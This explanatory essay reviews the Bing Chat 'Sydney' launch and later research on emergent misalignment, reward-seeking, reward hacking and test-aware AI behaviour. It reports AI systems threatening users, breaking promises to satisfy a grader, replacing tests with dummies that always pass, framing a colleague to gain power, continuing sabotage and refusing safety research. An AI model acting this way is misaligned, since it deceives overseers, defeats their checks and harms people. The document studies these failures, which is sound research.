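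Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* recounts a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot built on an unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine. OpenAI said the model needed more training to reduce its inaccurate and strange answers, and Microsoft launched it anyway. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a delay, since Bing Chat would compete with ChatGPT for users, and after the scandal it had a reason to publicize its objection. But OpenAI knew the model at least as well as anyone, and its warning described fairly accurately what then went wrong.

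The timing also suggests that Microsoft launched Bing Chat before OpenAI had finished safety-testing GPT-4. OpenAI allowed six months for those tests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. If the six months ended with GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, they began around mid-September 2022, and both the India test and the launch of Bing Chat fell within them.

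Microsoft argued that it could have found these problems only by releasing the product. In its review of the first week, the company wrote that the only way to improve such an unfamiliar product was to let people use it. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, had made a similar point to Axios, and *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as saying, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, went further, saying that the behaviour Roose encountered would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Fortune (2023) reported his remark alongside the complaints from India.

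This argument has some merit. The public is inventive and far outnumbers any team of hired testers. One of the stranger effects, in which the chatbot looked up news of its own misconduct, could occur only after that news had been published. Microsoft had also limited the preview to a small group and introduced its cap on conversations within ten days. Mowshowitz granted that no team a company hired could match the whole internet, but he thought Microsoft could have done far better by paying people to attack the system before release.

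The India test is the main difficulty for Scott's argument. About eleven weeks before the launch, real users had encountered the same belligerence and described it on Microsoft's forum. So even if no laboratory test could have revealed the problem, a field test already had. It is also reasonable to ask why a company that says it must learn from the public didn't read the complaints.

Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but she was less forgiving about the general danger, which everyone in the industry knew. In 2016 Microsoft had taken down another chatbot, Tay, in under 24 hours after it began using racist language on Twitter. More recently, Meta had withdrawn a bot trained on scientific papers after its output included a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Matsakis wanted companies to be open about their chatbots' faults and how they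 had built the systems, though she didn't conclude that they should withdraw every chatbot that misbehaves. She pointed out that Microsoft had not at first disclosed that it had tested the Bing chatbot in India.

### Mowshowitz on the race and the alarm

Karnofsky wrote about the launch only as a bad sign. Mowshowitz, writing a little over a week earlier, had no doubt that it did harm but thought it might also do some good. ChatGPT and Bing Chat had together drawn an enormous amount of money into AI and set companies racing, which he thought would probably make dangerous AI arrive sooner and turn out worse.

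Karnofsky had long feared that AI systems would seem obedient until they were powerful enough to take control, when it would be too late to learn anything. Bing Chat, by contrast, frightened many people while it was still "Mostly Harmless". If it had begun to hunt down its users, Microsoft could have switched it off. He thought that, with luck, the people building AI systems would notice how hard the systems already were to predict, and more researchers would learn to investigate them properly before the stakes rose.

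He also saw ways the alarm might backfire. Companies might adopt precautions that stopped the visible accidents and convinced everyone involved that things were fine, which is very close to Karnofsky's warning about false reassurance. Other companies might also conclude that a scandalous launch is worthwhile because the attention helps them more than the complaints hurt. He answered "Unclear" when asked whether the world was better off for having noticed Bing Chat's behaviour.

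The stock market gave companies some reason to draw that lesson. Mowshowitz, who owned shares in Microsoft and Google, noted that Microsoft's share price fell from 272 dollars on 14 February to 258 on the 17th, a drop of about 5 per cent. Google's had fallen by about 10 per cent after a demonstration of its own chatbot that, he said, contained fewer errors than Microsoft's. By 19 February Microsoft was still up 11 per cent for the month, against 1 per cent for Google and 5 per cent for a fund that tracks the American market. Share prices move for many reasons, and a few weeks is a short time, but a rival's executive would not have concluded from these figures that Microsoft's haste had hurt the company.

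### Do companies take more care when the danger is greater?

Benjamin Hilton agreed that Microsoft had failed to test Bing Chat adequately, but he argued in his 80,000 Hours post that the launch is weak evidence of how companies would treat a dangerous system. He guessed that Microsoft was under pressure to ship before Google and that Microsoft and OpenAI had communicated badly, and later reporting has supported both guesses. The researcher who told The New Yorker that the breach was ignored is Hilton's brother, whose former job at OpenAI Hilton disclosed.

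Hilton compared Bing Chat to *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a video game famous for its bugs when it came out in 2014. A company that sells a buggy game annoys its customers and then fixes it, but a company that releases something able to kill people stands to lose far more, so it has much more reason to be careful. Bing Chat could be cruel, but it gave out little harmful information that people couldn't easily find on the internet. On this view, Microsoft was careless because the stakes were low. Hilton did think the episode showed that companies might release AI systems before they were ready to win a race, and that this would probably be true of dangerous systems as well as safe ones. But he expected the greater danger of those systems to make companies more cautious.

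Hilton's argument only works if companies can tell which systems are dangerous. He recognised this and said the race was especially worrying if someone might build a dangerous system without realising it, though he guessed that nobody would accidentally build one capable of causing a large catastrophe. Karnofsky was much less confident that developers would know. If they don't understand what training has produced, they can't adjust their caution to suit it.

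Hilton's prediction has since had a fair test, because the systems have become far more dangerous. The early evidence went against it. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since much of the work can be automated, but one tester called the change "reckless".

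OpenAI's actions in August 2026 fit Hilton's view much better. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It did so because of a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

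This cost OpenAI money. Many other workloads remained paused while it moved them to more secure environments, giving priority to safety and alignment work, as Help Net Security noted. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Automatic classifiers check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to other programs, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. An alert should reach OpenAI's staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run, according to Fortune (2026). By comparison, Microsoft responded to Bing Chat by ending conversations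 after five turns.

So OpenAI was willing to slow down when it saw a serious danger, as Hilton would have expected. But it acted after a breach had happened. Hilton had been thinking mainly about whether a company would release a dangerous product. A company can be careful about its releases and still have an accident with a model it is only training or testing, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that these internal risks grow as models improve.

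AI companies were also still competing. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. It may have had good reasons, but a company that pauses alone gives its rivals two weeks to catch up or pull ahead, and the incentive Karnofsky described is still there when the pause ends.

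## Later experiments on role-play, trained goals and safety training

Outsiders can no longer test the model behind Bing Chat. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) notes that Microsoft ran Bing Chat on versions of OpenAI's models that are no longer available and that OpenAI probably never offered to other developers. Researchers have studied other models instead. Their results can show whether the things Karnofsky guessed at happen in language models at all, but not why Bing Chat threatened people.

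### Stories that change behaviour

Karnofsky contrasted acting out a story with having a goal, and mentioned only in passing that acting out a story could be dangerous too. A later experiment has given that remark much more weight. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, using "misalignment" to refer to the model's behaviour.

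OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers made the model broadly malicious, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did no harm. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

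The team then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into components, each of which tends to become active on a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and turned each one up in the original model. Ten strongly affected how malicious its answers were. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. After training that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out its working, sometimes named the character it was adopting, including DAN, from the ChatGPT users' prompt.

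This looks like role-play, although no user had set up a role. The fine-tuning examples showed an assistant giving people bad help, and training on them seems to have strengthened a whole character who behaves that way. Such a character could do real damage in a system that writes software or handles money, even without long-term aims.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched web text for the stories themselves. They fine-tuned four smaller open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. Amplifying a single component in a well-behaved version of one of them, Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. The researchers then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each one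 activated the harmful components. Descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and many sarcastic opinion pieces ranked high.

That is close to Karnofsky's guess about "a kind of story it's seen before", although the match is only a correlation. The models' makers haven't published their training data, so the researchers used a public collection of web pages as a stand-in. When they fine-tuned the models on lightly cleaned-up versions of the high-ranking pages, misaligned answers stayed below 5 per cent and many replies became incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same pages produced up to 10 per cent misaligned answers, with few incoherent replies. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the models already learn the villain in the first stage of training and that fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role. On that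 reading, examples of an assistant answering like a villain have much more effect than extra pages about villains, because the model has already learned from many such pages.

Nothing suggests that Microsoft trained Bing Chat on bad advice, but any model trained on web text would have learned about the same villainous characters, and a conversation might lead it to play one without further training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined how this could happen by measuring how close a model's internal activity was to that of its usual assistant character, and which user messages moved it away. Requests for technical explanations or help with a limited task kept the model in character. It drifted when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings or describe what it experienced, confided in it emotionally, or asked it to write in someone else's voice. Roose's questions about a shadow self were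 much like the messages that caused this drift.

The model's position depended mostly on the latest message, and less on how far it had already drifted. This fits poorly with Microsoft's emphasis on conversation length. A long conversation may simply give the user more time to arrive at messages like Roose's. Bing Chat may also have had weaker training than the models in this study, in which case errors could have built up as Gwern described.

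### How much developers can now see

Developers now know a little more about their models than they did when Karnofsky wrote. Wang and colleagues could tell their misaligned models from their normal ones by the activity of the toxic-persona component, sometimes before their ordinary tests detected a problem. With a tool like this in February 2023, Microsoft could have checked whether a similar component was active when Bing Chat made its threats, which would have been better evidence than the transcripts people were arguing over.

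However, the method works mostly on misalignment that researchers have already found. Betley's result was a surprise, and researchers began the search for its causes with models they already knew to be misaligned. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 components whose descriptions seemed relevant, but only 25 produced misaligned answers when turned up. The components that had changed most during training were no more effective than the rest. Even with a reliable detector for villainous characters, a developer would not know what a model will do over a long task, or whether it has learned some bad habit that isn't villainous.

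### Sydney in later models

Newer models have meanwhile learned from text about Bing Chat. Gwern predicted that every article, tweet and comment about the chatbot would enter the training data of later models and create "an easily-located 'Sydney' concept". About a year and a half after the episode, Gwern reported in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that people had found Sydney-like characters in several newer models. The most striking samples came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that had not been fine-tuned to behave like a chatbot. Gwern expected the character to become stronger once models also learned from images, because much of what Sydney wrote survives only in screenshots. These observations don't include a count of how often the character appeared, and at least some users were invoking it on purpose.

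Milička and Bednářová tested the idea more systematically. They asked 12 models from five companies for children's fables with a hidden meaning, for example about how humans and AI should live together. Each model wrote some fables with no special instructions, some under the leaked Bing Chat instructions, and some after the single sentence "You are Sydney". They planned 4,536 fables in total, covering 21 pairs of animals and six topics.

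Newer models could play Sydney from that one sentence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also reproduced Bing Chat's habit of writing runs of nearly identical phrases. Gwern had attributed the habit to a lack of RLHF, while Milička and Bednářová suspect a badly chosen method of selecting words. Neither fault is likely in a polished commercial model, so Claude may have learned the repetition as part of the character, though Milička and Bednářová give only one example. Under the leaked instructions, the same model said it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable.

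The researchers told the models whom to play and asked only for stories, so the fables don't show that any model would play Sydney without being told to, or that it would threaten someone if it did. They do show that Microsoft didn't get rid of the character by withdrawing the chatbot. A developer who trains on web text now starts with a model whose training data includes a detailed account of an AI threatening its users.

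### Aims that follow the grader

Karnofsky's larger fear was that trial-and-error training would give a system unintended aims, such as telling a judge whatever the judge will believe. Such a system is hard to catch because it usually gives the same answers as an honest one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

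The researchers take two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader, an automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developer, and the second if it follows the grader. The documents never describe how an AI system responds to these preferences, so neither copy can imitate an example. The researchers use fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt, which models sometimes recognise as a test.

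They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that the company had saved during reinforcement learning, without any safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a programming task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

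The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Swapping the documents roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. In a transcript chosen as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and made a promise it was already planning to break.

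The team also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, successive versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, behaviour changed much less between versions. So reinforcement learning had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

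This is much closer to what Karnofsky feared than Bing Chat's threats were. The threats hardly helped to distinguish a chatbot playing a part from one with goals. In the o3 experiment, the copies differ in what each party wants according to their documents, and the effect grows with reinforcement learning, as he expected. Someone could still describe o3 as playing the part of an AI that wants a high score, but that part has much the same consequences as a goal if training strengthens it and it determines whether the model keeps a promise.

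Getting a program past its tests is a modest goal, though, and involves no plan to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. The tasks were short, the evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was small or uncertain. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They checked it on three models that they had trained to please a known party, and on most tests it failed to identify the one that was meant to please users. They attribute this failure more to that model's training than to the method.

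Researchers disagree about whether such habits lead to wider misbehaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tried to produce the same effect in two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. Both models learned to cheat well. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before starting, and in one environment it replaced a program that the tests relied on with a dummy that always reported success. But both models showed almost no wider misbehaviour on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed one, as it had before the training.

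Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks and only a slight general drive to cheat. They concede that their training may have been too weak or too limited to software. They also note that Anthropic had taught its models about the cheats beforehand with synthetic documents, which may have linked cheating to a malicious character. If that is right, Karnofsky's two explanations are harder to separate than he supposed, because reinforcement learning rewards the cheating, but what the model has learned about cheats influences how it behaves elsewhere.

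*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides some support for this. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations. In a second set of runs, they stated in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models cheated too, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The scoring was the same in both sets of runs, so the difference came from the prompt. The effect may not be general, since Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

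### Why better behaviour can mislead

Karnofsky expected Bing Chat to become less weird and warned that this might give people false reassurance. Emergent misalignment also seemed easy for developers to fix at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and found that fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misaligned answers.

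In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three fixes of this kind: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and using training prompts like Jose and Stastny's. Each could appear to succeed in standard tests, but when the prompt contained certain cues, the models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones. The researchers warn of "a false sense of security", which is nearly Karnofsky's phrase. Because the cues can be hard to predict, a developer can't be sure of finding the problem by adding more test questions.

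Jose and Stastny fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests, hoping to protect the model against misalignment in advance. The model adopted this view and kept to it under hostile questioning and in debate, so an interview at that stage would have suggested that the protection had worked. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The experiment used one model, with four or five runs of each kind, and the documents had caused a little misalignment even before the reinforcement learning.

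Asking a model questions can also reveal much less misalignment than giving it a task. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In one run, a small model called Olmo 7B gave misaligned answers to 2.5 per cent of the questions from Betley's study. In a simulated trading firm, where it could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules, it framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time.

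That was an extreme case. A second run of the same model gave 39 per cent, and the larger models in the study were mostly less misaligned. None had been through a commercial developer's full safety training after learning to cheat, so the experiment can't show how much that would have helped. But a developer who had only chatted with the first model would have missed most of the problem. Someone who only chatted with Bing Chat risked overestimating the danger, because its conversations were alarming but it could do very little.

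UK AISI has also tested whether commercial models would sabotage AI research, and none attempted it unprompted. Models in earlier rounds had frequently refused to help with safety research, but two of Anthropic's newer Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. When given a sabotage attempt that was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it in 7 per cent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

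The institute cautioned against relying too heavily on these results, partly because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. A thoroughly honest model might recognise tests just as often, so this doesn't prove that models behave better because of it. But the late version of o3 kept or broke its promise largely depending on how its documents described the grader. A model like that could do well on any safety test it recognised, so its score would be poor evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading it.
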